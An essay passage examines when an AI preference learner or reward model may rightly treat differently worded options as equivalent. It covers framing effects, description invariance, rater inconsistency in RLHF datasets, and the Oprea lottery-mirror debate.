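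Their criticism also applies to a method resembling a preference learner. In 2001, three decision theorists considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's earlier answers to hypothetical questions about risk. The answers are inconsistent with expected utility theory. The method estimates how far the patient seems to overweight or underweight each probability, replaces those weights with the true probabilities, and chooses accordingly. Infante and colleagues reply that people in such surveys know the probabilities because the question states them. Someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1% chance will say so if asked, so she doesn't have a false belief, even though her answers look as if she did.

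They don't object to a doctor making a patient's answers consistent to reach a decision, as long as nobody claims to have discovered the patient's real preferences. They call this adjustment "regularization". The term arguably also applies to fitting a reward model to inconsistent ratings.

The woman with the box is different from this patient. If someone asks her how likely the box is to be empty, she will say one in ten, but the right answer is zero. The system can correct that belief without assuming that there is a more rational self inside her.

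In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim, one of the economists behind the compound-interest experiment, uses cases like this to defend correction in general. He agrees that "true preferences" may not exist. He thinks people probably weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and may weigh them differently each time. He distinguishes *direct* judgments, about things a person cares about for their own sake, from *indirect* judgments, about what leads to those things. He argues that economists have shown only that people get indirect judgments wrong.

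In Bernheim's example, Norma looked into a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, but now misremembers the pears as bananas. She likes bananas more than apples, and apples more than pears, so she picks the yellow box. Bernheim calls a choice a mistake if it meets two conditions. The person must have understood her options in a way that conflicts with the information available to her (characterization failure), and there must be another option that she would choose over this one without the misunderstanding. Norma's choice meets both. The definition compares her choice with the one she would make without the misunderstanding, so it doesn't rely on a hidden set of true preferences.

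Whether the woman meets the first condition depends on what "available" means. Unlike Norma, who had seen the pears, the woman has never seen the digit, although it follows from what she knows. The history student fails the condition on any reading, because no information available to him shows that Cicero and Tully are the same man.

Sugden, who co-wrote the original critique, answers Bernheim in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. He accepts that correcting Norma may be "unexceptionable", but he objects to the compound-interest experiment. A sum to be paid later and a rate of return are two ways of summarizing the same investment, and he thinks neither is more correct, just as neither of two languages is. An ordinary person doesn't first work out the payment and then discount it for the delay. If she has no belief about the payment, there is no false belief to correct.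 He calls it elitist to treat people's ignorance of the mathematics of compound interest as evidence that they choose badly.

Sugden is right that failing a test on compound interest doesn't show that a person has mispriced a particular investment. Many untrained subjects priced theirs about right or too high. His comparison with languages is less convincing. The investor will receive $20 on a certain day and can spend it, and the rate of 2% a day matters to her because of that payment.

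Others defend purification without assuming an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2023) bases it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. Thoma likewise suggests that purified preferences are the ones a person *ought* to have, given her underlying desires and commitments. Sugden replies that these desires and commitments may shift with context as much as her choices do.

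### When her values leave the ranking open

Joe's trouble with cake and fruit is an example of incomplete preferences, which McKenzie and colleagues use to defend many framing effects. Expected utility theory requires that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If she is exactly indifferent between a hat and $15, one more cent must make her prefer the money. But she may value the hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no view on whether it is better than $15. In that case, she may still have no preference if offered $16 instead.

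McKenzie and colleagues describe two sources of such gaps. One is imprecise values. Suppose she cares about two features of an item and gives the first between two and three times the weight of the second. An item that scores 5 on both is better than one that scores 4 and 6, because its extra point on the first feature is worth at least two points on the second, where it scores only one point lower. Compared with an item that scores 4 and 7.5, it scores 2.5 points lower on the second feature, which may be more or less than the extra point is worth, so her values don't determine which item is better.

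The other source is conflict between values. In an example from Sartre, a student is torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying home to support his mother. He accepts both duties but has no principle for deciding between them.

Suppose a person's values don't rank two options, and no other available option is better than either. She can then choose one option under one description and the other under a different description without choosing something worse. McKenzie and colleagues call this lack of a ranking *normative* incompleteness. In a footnote, they distinguish it from *epistemic* incompleteness, in which her values and beliefs determine which option is best but she can't process the information well enough to find it.

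Her difficulty with the box is epistemic. She wants money, so her values rank $200 above $190, and her only obstacle is that she can't work out that the box holds $200. No calculation would help her with the hat. An unrecognized equivalence can therefore keep her from finding a ranking that her values determine, but it can't be the reason her values don't determine a ranking.

The lung cancer patient may have both problems. Once she sees that the two sets of figures match, she still has to weigh the immediate risk of surgery against a better chance of being alive in five years, and she may have no settled view about that.

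A standard preference learner can't record the difference. It assigns each option a number, so one option must rank higher unless the numbers are exactly equal. If she sometimes takes the hat over $16 and sometimes takes the money, the learner may value the hat at $16 and treat her inconsistency as noise. It would then choose $17 over the hat on her behalf, although her values don't require that choice.

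Thoma argues that there may be several permissible ways for a person to make her preferences precise, and that until she has picked one, no precise measure of her welfare is the right one. Economists might reply that the person *ought* to have complete preferences, so the learner is only supplying what rationality requires. Thoma calls this the precision fallacy. She agrees that people ought to make their preferences precise, and thinks the best argument for this is that inconsistent choosers are open to sure losses, like someone who pays an estate agent a fee every time she switches between two flats. Infante and colleagues question that argument, because someone who never trades can't lose money by trading, whether or not her preferences are consistent.

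Savage once had to correct himself in this way. The economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Savage chose the certain sum. Allais also asked him to choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Savage chose the chance at the larger prize, although his own axioms forbid that combination of choices.

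Savage imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. In each pair of options, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option he picks, so only the other 11 matter. Both choices are then between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. Savage preferred the certain sum, changed his second answer, and felt that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they deny that he had found the only correct answer, because he had consulted one more inclination and decided to trust it. Someone else could accept the same reasoning, prefer the ten chances in eleven, and change the first answer instead. Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological fact about which of the two answers better reflects a person's attitude to risk.

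An analyst who fills such a gap tends to bring in their own values. Thoma gives the examples of writers on nudging who assume that people really prefer the healthier snack, and methods that "debias" people by making them neutral about risk. There may be good reasons to favor health, but an analyst who acts on them is no longer just helping people get what they want.

A system can still correct people whose rankings are incomplete. Bernheim sets aside choices that rest on misunderstandings and counts one option as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If a person values an object at anywhere from $3 to $5, depending on how it is described, he does not narrow that range. By this rule, a system could stop the woman from paying $25 for the hat, but it would have no grounds for overruling her at prices between $10 and $20.

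### Whose concepts describe the options?

People define what they want in their own concepts, and the system may describe the world with different ones. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, called this the pointers problem in a 2020 essay. He argued that human values concern variables in the person's own model of the world. A system that acts on those values needs to find what, if anything, corresponds to those variables in its own model or in the world. Suppose someone sincerely wants her grandmother's ghost to be at peace. A system whose model contains no ghosts must decide whether to drop that goal or reinterpret it, perhaps as a wish to honor her grandmother's memory.

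Suppose the woman says she dislikes boxes that might be empty. In her picture of the world, the $200 box is one of them, but in the system's, arithmetic guarantees that it is full. The system could translate her dislike as applying to boxes that could be empty given the true digits of the square root of 2, which excludes this box. Or it could translate it as applying to boxes whose contents she doesn't know, which includes this box until someone tells her the digit. Her words and her choices so far fit both translations.

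The economist Michael Bacharach thought decision theory faced this difficulty everywhere. Infante and colleagues quote his remark that decision theory has "no unproblematically given 'same things'". Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, quotes his definition of a frame as "the set of concepts or predicates an agent uses in thinking about the world." Joe's choices are inconsistent only for a theorist who treats "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as the same thing. If Joe thinks of them as two different options, he can rank them differently without contradicting himself.

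*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, 2024) makes a related criticism, that preferences leave out the "thick" content of human values. A thick concept, such as cruelty or loyalty, both describes and evaluates. A record that someone preferred one message to another doesn't show that she found the other disloyal. A system without the concept of loyalty may treat two messages as equivalent when she would not. The paper proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of an assistant, instead of trying to match preferences.

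Bernheim accepts that an analyst has to decide which features of a situation a person cares about. In his example, a planner orders lunch for a man named Norman. If Norman cares only about what he eats, the planner can copy his usual order. But if he also cares about ordering for himself, his past orders show only how he ranks meals he orders himself, not what the planner should order for him. Bernheim recommends assuming that people don't care about the experience of choosing except as it affects what they get, largely because their choices would otherwise be of little use to a planner. A preference learner that chooses on someone's behalf relies on the same assumption, so it rules out one of the main reasons she might want it to do what she chose, which is that she cares about choosing for herself.

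Still, the need to translate isn't by itself a reason to leave her choices alone. A system that only follows orders also has to work out what she means by "the cash" or "the same as last time". Some translations are also easy to check. Bernheim suggests asking people *whether* they care about a feature, which is simpler than asking how much. The system could ask the woman whether she would still dislike the box if she knew it was full.

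### Where the case is strongest and weakest

The case for staying with the person's own point of view is strongest when the person values each option for its own sake and their values don't rank the options. Sartre's student, deciding whether to join the war or stay with his mother, could learn everything about the war and his mother's health and still have no answer. A system that chose for him would have to decide for itself how much each duty counts. Information that might help, such as what it is like to have abandoned one's mother, could also change him so much that his later judgment would have little authority over his present choice.

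The case is weakest for money and other things people want only as a means to something else. Infante and colleagues concede this for some energy markets, where competing suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. They think it reasonable to call these choices mistakes, because paying less for the same energy is better regardless of how anyone perceives it. Sugden similarly says that a financial adviser can tell a client that a larger pension is better for him without knowing whether he will spend it on a cruise or leave it to stray dogs.

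The same reasoning applies to the box. The woman is better off with $200 than $190 even if she hasn't decided what to do with the extra $10. She may still want the system to take the cash, because she likes making her own decisions or doesn't trust a calculation she hasn't checked. If she would give up $10 for either reason, she wants more from the choice than money.

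## When the supposed equivalence is false or leaves something out

The case for correcting the woman with the box rests on arithmetic, which can prove that the box and the envelope both hold $200. A preference learner will seldom have such proof. More often, it will treat two descriptions as equivalent because the texts look alike or because a theory of rational choice gives no weight to the difference between them. The equivalence may then be spurious, meaning that it is false or ignores a difference the person has reason to care about. A system that relies on a spurious equivalence will correct a sensible response as if it were a mistake.

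### Wording that carries information

Two logically equivalent sentences can give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. In 2006, the psychologists Sher and McKenzie argued that responding differently to two wordings is irrational only if the wordings are also *information equivalent*, meaning that a listener learns nothing relevant from one that she wouldn't learn from the other.

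McKenzie and colleagues describe a four-ounce measuring cup with water up to the two-ounce line. The cup is both half full and half empty. But in experiments, speakers were more likely to call it half empty if it had started out full. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore guess that the water level has fallen, although neither phrase literally means that.

A speaker's wording can also reveal an opinion. In a 1989 study by Duchon and colleagues, people played the supervisor of several research teams. They gave a team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 of the 50 had failed. Sher and McKenzie studied the people who write such reports to see whether the wording carried real information. They told participants about a team whose members and achievements were very impressive or very unimpressive, and asked them to describe its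 record to a manager. Participants were more likely to mention successes if the team was strong.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large a budget difference the wording could justify. Suppose half of all teams are strong, and speakers mention successes for 80% of strong teams and 50% of weak ones, and failures for the rest. By Bayes' rule, a manager who hears about successes should think the team is strong with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. A manager who hears about failures should put it at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. If a strong team deserves $100,000 and a weak one $50,000, the managers should set budgets of about $80,800 and $64,300. A learner that treated the reports as equivalent would wrongly record the $16,500 difference as bias. But if the managers' budgets differed by $30,000, the information in the wording would explain only a little over half of that,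 and the rest could still be bias.

Leong and colleagues found that the word "made" gives a similar hint about the basketball player who made 40% of his shots. Fisher notes that the hint is useful only to a listener who doesn't already know what counts as a good percentage. A scout who knows the league average learns nothing from the word "made", so the hint can't justify her rating the player higher. A preference learner can therefore test whether the hint explains a person's ratings by telling her how the player compares with others and seeing whether the two descriptions still affect her differently.

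Who chose the words also matters. In most experiments, the researchers assign the wording at random, so it carries no information. The participants usually don't know this and may respond as they would to an ordinary speaker. A system that learned only from such experiments might infer that people should ignore wording everywhere.

A system that rewords information can create the opposite problem. Suppose it converts every doctor's report into survival rates to keep the wording from swaying the patient. A patient who takes "survive" as a sign of the doctor's confidence will see that sign in every report, even when the doctor would have given the death rate.

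Information leakage doesn't justify every framing effect. McKenzie and colleagues say that the circumstances that lead speakers to choose a wording must also justify listeners' responses to it. Nobody has shown that this holds for the disease problem, in which 600 people are at risk and the choice is between a certain outcome and a gamble. One version describes both programs in terms of lives saved and the other describes both in terms of deaths, so it is hard to see how the wording could favor either program.

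### When "200" means "at least 200"

The disease problem may contain a different false equivalence, in which the person and the system understand the same number differently. Someone who reads that a program will save 200 people may take this to mean *at least* 200. The gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, so it saves 200 on average. On her reading, the certain program saves at least as many people as the gamble does on average.

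Now suppose she takes "400 people will die" under the certain program to mean that at least 400 will die. The program then saves at most 200 people, and the gamble does at least as well. She can choose the certain program in the first version and the gamble in the second without making any mistake. A system that made her choices match would treat the two descriptions as the same program, even though she understood them as different programs.

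The psychologist David Mandel tested this explanation in 2014. In two experiments, the framing effect disappeared when he wrote that "exactly" 200 people would be saved or "exactly" 400 would die, and it returned when he wrote "at least". In a third experiment, most participants who saw the usual wording said they read the numbers as minimums, and the size of the framing effect depended heavily on how people read the numbers.

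Others have found a framing effect even when people do not read the stated number as a minimum. Simmons and Nelson (2013) added "exactly" to the problem and still found the effect. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) used instructions, examples and quizzes to teach participants that if 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die. People who understood this still showed a robust effect. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that similar effects occur with gambles for money, where hardly anyone would take a stated sum as a minimum.

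A related complaint is that the standard problem describes the certain program only in part, mentioning the 200 who live or the 400 who die but not both. When Kühberger stated both numbers in 1995, the framing effect disappeared. But *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports a replication with 1,697 participants, 477 of whom chose between completely described options. Incomplete descriptions explained part of the usual effect, but some of it remained when the descriptions were complete.

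The evidence suggests that many people read the numbers as minimums, but this can't explain the whole effect. A preference learner doesn't need to know how common this reading is, since it can ask each person how many people she thinks the program would save. If she says "200 or more", the two descriptions mean different things to her, but if she says "200, and the other 400 die", this reading can't explain why her choice changes with the wording.

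People can misread follow-up questions too. The *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* raises this possibility for questions about how certain people feel.

### How finely to divide outcomes

People who agree on all the facts can also disagree about whether two outcomes are the same. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay when he could be in the mountains.

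Maurice's preferences seem to go in a circle. The circle disappears if staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Only the first is cowardly, and Maurice cares whether he is being cowardly.

But anyone can escape any charge of inconsistency this way. A person who prefers surgery under one description and radiation under another could say that surgery described in terms of survival and surgery described in terms of death are different outcomes. Broome therefore proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

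A preference learner that followed Broome's rule would still need to be told which differences make a preference rational. Fisher's version of description invariance requires the same kind of judgment, because it excuses a person only if the difference she suspects would be a *good* reason to value the two descriptions differently.

Suppose the woman knows that the box holds $200 and still likes it less than the envelope. If it is unreasonable to care whether money depends on an obscure digit, the box and the envelope are the same outcome and her dislike is a mistake. But if disliking puzzles is as acceptable as disliking olives, they are different outcomes, and a system that treats them as the same ignores something she cares about. Arithmetic can't settle which view is right. The system could count outcomes as different whenever she cares about the difference, but then it could never use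 description invariance to show that she was wrong, because she could always say that she cares about the description itself.

José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Frame It Again* (2020), arguing that someone can rationally value the same thing in two ways while knowing it is the same thing. In his example from Greek tragedy, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail to Troy. He prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships and his people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

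Bermúdez thinks that a rational person in this position should look at the choice from both points of view and compare what each brings out. McKenzie and colleagues find this a promising way to think about conflicts between values but say the theory is far from settled. They also note that Bermúdez applies it to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but doesn't use it to explain simple framing effects like the one in the disease problem.

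The sacrifice seems to be both obedient and murderous whatever Agamemnon calls it. A full description would mention both features and leave him with one act to evaluate, and in the end he can only kill his daughter or not. But he could accept that description and still not know how to weigh the two features. He may need to consider them separately to find out.

A system that gives each act a single score loses information about how strong the reasons are on each side. Agamemnon has powerful reasons to sacrifice his daughter and powerful reasons not to, and averaging them might produce a score near zero, the same as for an act he doesn't care about at all.

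### Similar texts that differ

So far, somebody has looked closely at each pair of descriptions, but a system that handles millions of texts needs an automatic method. In one common approach, a program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for identical texts and lower for texts that have less in common.

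Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the method to ask whether the ratings that developers collect for RLHF reflect real preferences. They study PRISM, in which people score chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful various requests to a chatbot are, from 0 to 100. They search for similar items that the same person rated, with a similarity cutoff of 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. They call a pair inconsistent if its ratings differ by at least 15 points.

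In PRISM, this turned up 136 inconsistent pairs. All but one had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the other pairs, the person may have liked one answer better. For a closer analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were the same. Some of these ratings are hard to defend. One person gave the same short exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Because these cases were selected for being inconsistent, they can't show how common such behavior is, but they do show that ratings can vary widely even when the wording is the same.

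In PluriHarms, the 0.7 cutoff picked out seven pairs of requests, which gave 673 pairs of ratings. One researcher judged that three of the seven were equivalent and that in the other four, one version was meaningfully worse, for example because it asked for more graphic detail or lacked a stated protective purpose. A learner that treated every pair above the cutoff as equivalent would therefore have been wrong about four of the seven, by that researcher's judgment.

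The three supposedly equivalent pairs produced these results:

| Subject of the requests | Pairs of ratings | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Gap of more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Software security | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Safety systems at a power plant | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Overall, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that these raters had no settled view and formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

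But the two pairs with large gaps both use technical language. Someone who doesn't know the vocabulary may not realize that two requests are for the same thing, and may rate one as dangerous and the other as routine engineering. One rater gave the two versions of the power plant request scores of 100 and 0. If that rater didn't understand the second version, they failed to recognize an equivalence, and their views about harm may have been the same for both.

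Judging by the averages, the two technical pairs may have different explanations. For software security, the averages are almost equal, so the large gaps must go in both directions and mostly cancel out. Unstable or careless ratings would produce this pattern. For the power plant, the average was 15 points lower with the second wording, as we would expect if that wording was harder to understand or just sounded less alarming. The bank pair is a poor comparison because almost everyone found both requests harmless, which left little room for disagreement.

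It is also doubtful that the pairs are equivalent. One version of the bank request is about senior executives in general and the other is about the current chief executive. The two are equally harmless, but they are different questions. One version of the security request specifies that nobody will exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers treat a stated protective purpose as a reason for a lower harm rating, and a careful rater might have done the same here.

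Two additions to the study would help to separate these explanations. Raters could restate each request in their own words, which would show whether they understood it. They could also rate the same wording twice, some time apart. If those two ratings differed as much as the ratings of differently worded requests, the change in wording would not explain the difference.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. They measured inconsistency here within themes, such as privacy, rather than between equivalent pairs. For each person, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance they would expect from a random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings within a theme are about as scattered as her ratings in general.

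This measure can penalize people for noticing differences. Suppose a theme contains five requests that range from mild to severe. One rater scores them 90, 95, 100, 95 and 100, which gives a variance of 14. Another scores them 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100, which gives a variance of 1,064. If both have a variance of 1,000 across random selections of their ratings, their ratios are 0.014 and about 1.06. The second rater looks like someone answering at random, but they may have judged each request carefully and might give the same scores next week.

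Raters with low ratios also rated the requests 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistent people are more permissive. But people may get low ratios just by rating nearly everything in a theme as harmful. A developer who filtered raters this way could end up with a stricter system while believing the filter had only removed noise.

### Teaching a model to ignore wording

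Developers have good reasons to want reward models that are less sensitive to wording. In 2025, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues published reWordBench, a test that rewrites reward models' inputs in ways meant to preserve the meaning or the correct ranking of the answers. Even small changes could make leading reward models much less accurate. The researchers then trained a model to give paraphrases similar scores, which also made it more robust to other kinds of rewriting.

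The method works well if the paraphrases really do mean the same thing to the people whose preferences the model is learning. Consider the apologies "I'm sorry I hurt you" and "I'm sorry you were hurt". An automatic paraphraser might well swap one for the other, but only the first admits fault. Suppose a person would score them 8 and 3. In a simplified version of the training, the model chooses scores *r*₁ and *r*₂ to minimize

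(*r*₁ − 8)² + (*r*₂ − 3)² + λ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

where λ is the weight on treating the two alike. The gap between the best scores is 5/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 0, the model reproduces the person's scores. With λ = 2, it scores the apologies 6 and 5, and most of her preference for the honest one has disappeared. More ratings from her of the same two apologies wouldn't help if the weight on similarity grew along with them.

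Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, face a similar difficulty when testing language models on decisions such as which patient to treat first or whether to take down a post. In their test, FRAGILE, they retell each situation in ways meant to preserve the facts and count how often the model changes its decision. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a post unsafe for people" in one version and "a contested idea raising an open debate" in another. They treat both versions as describing the same underlying facts, but a site deciding whether to remove the post should surely consider whether it is dangerous or merely controversial.

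Retellings that emphasized different values reversed between 36% and 47% of decisions in the three main models tested. Plain paraphrases of the same situations also reversed 18% to 22%, which is much harder to defend because nothing of substance had changed. The instability that appears under paraphrasing probably also explains some of the reversals under the value-laden versions.

Another set of retellings changes whether the options emphasize effects this week or months from now. This too can add information, since a person might reasonably care how soon a patient will benefit. Hwang and colleagues then adjust the models' internal activity so that such wording affects their decisions less, and the number of reversals falls. Some of that reduction is an improvement. But the number can fall whether a model stops responding to irrelevant words or to a difference in the situation, so counting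 reversals isn't enough to distinguish the two.

### When a theory supplies the sameness

A theory can also make two things equivalent. A 10% chance of $25 pays $2.50 on average, so someone who thinks only the average should matter will value this gamble the same as $2.50 for sure.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, compared the two directly. He asked people to price sets of 100 imaginary boxes, for example 10 boxes with $25 in each and 90 empty ones. In the lottery version, a participant would get the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, she would get the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $2.50. A mirror has no risk, so anyone who prices this one above or below $2.50 has made a mistake.

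Earlier research had found that people tend to overprice unlikely gains and underprice likely ones, and to do the reverse with losses. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, describes this pattern. Oprea found it in both his lotteries and his mirrors, and it was about 97% as strong in the mirrors. People who made larger errors of this kind on mirrors also tended to depart further from the average on lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. In a version with students and five times the stakes, the pattern was weaker in both, and it was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

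Oprea concludes that much of this behavior comes from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth, and only indirectly from risk. He therefore thinks analysts should not build it into their measures of what is good for people.

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu replied in 2025 that many participants had been confused, and Simonsohn summarizes the main points on the blog Data Colada. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among those who made no errors, the median person priced mirrors correctly and priced lotteries as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of participants also valued a clearly worse option above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

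Confusion alone can produce the same pattern. Someone who picks a price at random between $0 and $25 will name $12.50 on average, which is far too much for a 10% chance of $25 and far too little for a 90% chance. Wu tried to avoid this problem by having people choose between two options instead of naming a price. They took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when the options were mirrors.

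Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the median does not show what many participants did. Among participants who made no errors on the questions, the *average* price of every mirror in the analysis still differed from its true value in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of their pricing errors were in that direction. He adds that the questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each wrong answer before continuing, and that the error rate on mirrors more than halved from the first question to the last.

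Both sides' figures can be right, because many of the people who understood the task could have priced the mirrors correctly while a large minority made errors, mostly in one direction. That would support Oprea's claim that difficulty alone can produce the pattern. It would give much less support to the idea that difficulty explains most of what people do with lotteries, and the critics' results for people who made no errors count against that idea.

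In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), the decision theorist Peter Wakker makes a different complaint. He accepts that people show the pattern without risk, but denies that this is a problem for prospect theory, since Kahneman and Tversky never said that the pattern was rational or that it occurred only with risk. He agrees with Oprea that the pattern should not guide policy. Wakker was one of the three theorists who developed the 2001 method of choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient, a method that removes such distortions.

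None of them says that people should be indifferent to risk. Oprea says he doesn't deny that people have risk preferences, only that the prices they put on lotteries reliably reveal them. He also doesn't claim that lotteries and mirrors are the same. A preference learner could easily overlook these qualifications, treat every departure from a gamble's average payoff as a mistake, and value the gamble at that average.

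Such a learner would do real harm to someone who wanted insurance. Suppose a woman has $250,000, including a house worth $200,000 that has a 1% chance of burning down this year. Her average loss is $2,000, and insurance costs $2,400. The learner would decline the policy on her behalf. But suppose her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a standard way of saying that each extra dollar matters less to her the more she has. Going without insurance is then as bad for her as losing about $3,990 for certain:

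$250,000 × (1 − e^(0.99 × ln 1 + 0.01 × ln 0.2)) ≈ $3,990

The policy is worth almost $1,600 more to her than it costs. She has made no arithmetic error, and under ordinary expected utility theory she should buy it.

A more careful learner might use a person's mistakes on mirrors to adjust her prices for lotteries. Suppose she would pay $6 for a 10% chance of $25 and $4 for its mirror. The mirror is worth $2.50, so she overpriced it by $1.50. Subtracting $1.50 from her lottery price leaves $4.50, still $2 above the average payoff. That $2 might reflect a genuine taste for long shots.

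This adjustment assumes she makes the same error in both cases. Oprea cites evidence that risk can make a problem harder to think about, in which case some of the remaining $2 would be confusion too. He also warns against using the rate of mistakes on mirrors as a direct measure of mistakes on lotteries. The adjustment is still better than treating all or none of the $3.50 as a mistake.

The original box is like a lottery to the woman, who can't find the digit, but like a mirror, with a certain payoff, to a system that can. Suppose she disliked risk and valued the box at $150 instead of $180. A system that didn't know the digit should not raise her valuation to $180 just because that is the average payoff, since her caution may be reasonable. A system that knew the digit could tell her that the box holds $200 without judging her caution, because the contents are no longer uncertain.

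## What people say when they are shown the equivalence

In the cases so far, a theorist, a developer or a computer has usually decided which descriptions count as the same. The reflection test leaves that decision to the person. Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1986 that if she would, on reflection, see two descriptions as the same problem, they should lead her to the same choice "even without the benefit of such reflection." Kahneman restated the idea in 2000, in a passage that McKenzie and colleagues quote. The decision maker should consider both versions and decide whether they differ enough to justify different choices. If she says they don't but still chooses differently, she is incoherent by her own standard, and no one has to make "any judgment from on high" about what is truly equivalent.

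This standard is lenient. Fisher's history student could study the names Cicero and Tully side by side and still take them for two men, so he meets it. A patient who thinks the doctor's wording told her something can say so. A preference learner can also apply the standard easily, by showing the person both descriptions and asking.

Tversky and Kahneman expected people to agree with description invariance. They wrote in 1984 that people are typically puzzled when they see that their answers to the disease problem conflict. These people still want the safe program when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, but they also want to be consistent. In 2002, Kahneman wrote that people who show framing effects "wish their minds were able to avoid them." McKenzie and colleagues point out that Tversky and Kahneman supported this with anecdotes and gave no figures.

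### Asking people about their own answers

In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) gave 31 students nine pairs of problems, keeping the two versions of each problem apart. She then showed them each pair together and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same way. On the disease problem, 65% of the students had answered the two versions differently, but only 10% said the two should be treated differently.

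Other pairs turned out differently. The students imagined lying on a hot beach while a friend offered to fetch a beer, either from a fancy hotel or from a run-down grocery store. It was the same beer, but 55% named different maximum prices and 60% said that the two situations should be treated differently. Frisch called this a "pseudo" framing effect, because the students disagreed with economists about what matters. (These figures come from Frisch's table, and the text gives different ones for some problems.)

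In 1993, Frisch looked at people whose answers to the disease problem had changed with the wording. McKenzie and colleagues report that 69% of them said the versions should be treated alike in one experiment, and 47% in another. A system that made each person's choices match across wordings would have contradicted the stated view of 31% of these people in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

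McKenzie and three co-workers then ran three experiments to test whether arguments would change people's minds. McKenzie and colleagues summarized the experiments in 2025, when the paper reporting them was still in preparation.

In the first, a patient is considering a new treatment. Her doctor can say either that it cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Participants saw a pie chart showing that the two statements match, and judged whether being influenced by the wording would be a mistake for the patient or in her best interest. Some first read an argument for description invariance, some an argument that the wording may reveal the doctor's opinion, some both and some neither. Just over half thought being influenced was in her best interest, and the arguments made no significant difference. Participants who thought so could accept that the figures matched and still think that a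 doctor who says "remain sick" is warning the patient.

The second experiment, described in Liu's *Are Framing Effects Reasonable?*, was about ground beef. In the scenario, a friend who knows a lot about food mentions that the beef is "85% lean" or "15% fat". Participants read both versions and rated how lean the beef was compared with other beef on the market. The wording changed the ratings of 45% of them. The researchers then showed the scenarios side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and let people revise their ratings. Only 15% did, mostly to make their ratings match.

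Participants also rated how reasonable it was to judge the beef differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. The average was 4.7, or somewhat unreasonable, but people whose own ratings had differed averaged 6.4, and the rest averaged 3.3. After everyone read arguments for and against description invariance, these two averages rose to 6.6 and 4.4, and only 2% changed their ratings of the beef.

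In this scenario, a well-informed friend's choice between "lean" and "fat" hints at how the beef compares with other beef, so the framing effect is easy to defend. The scenario is therefore weak evidence of whether people would defend a framing effect when the wording carries no information.

The third experiment used a slightly modified disease problem, and the researchers report results only for the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question. Of these, 71% chose the certain program when they read about lives saved and 55% when they read about deaths. About 20% switched between the versions, so roughly 18% must have switched in the usual direction and 2% in the other. Participants rated responding differently to the two versions as slightly reasonable, at 0.4 on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 1.3 among those who had switched and 0.1 among the others. This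 time the argument against description invariance was that a hard problem can have several reasonable perspectives, but neither it nor the argument for invariance had much effect.

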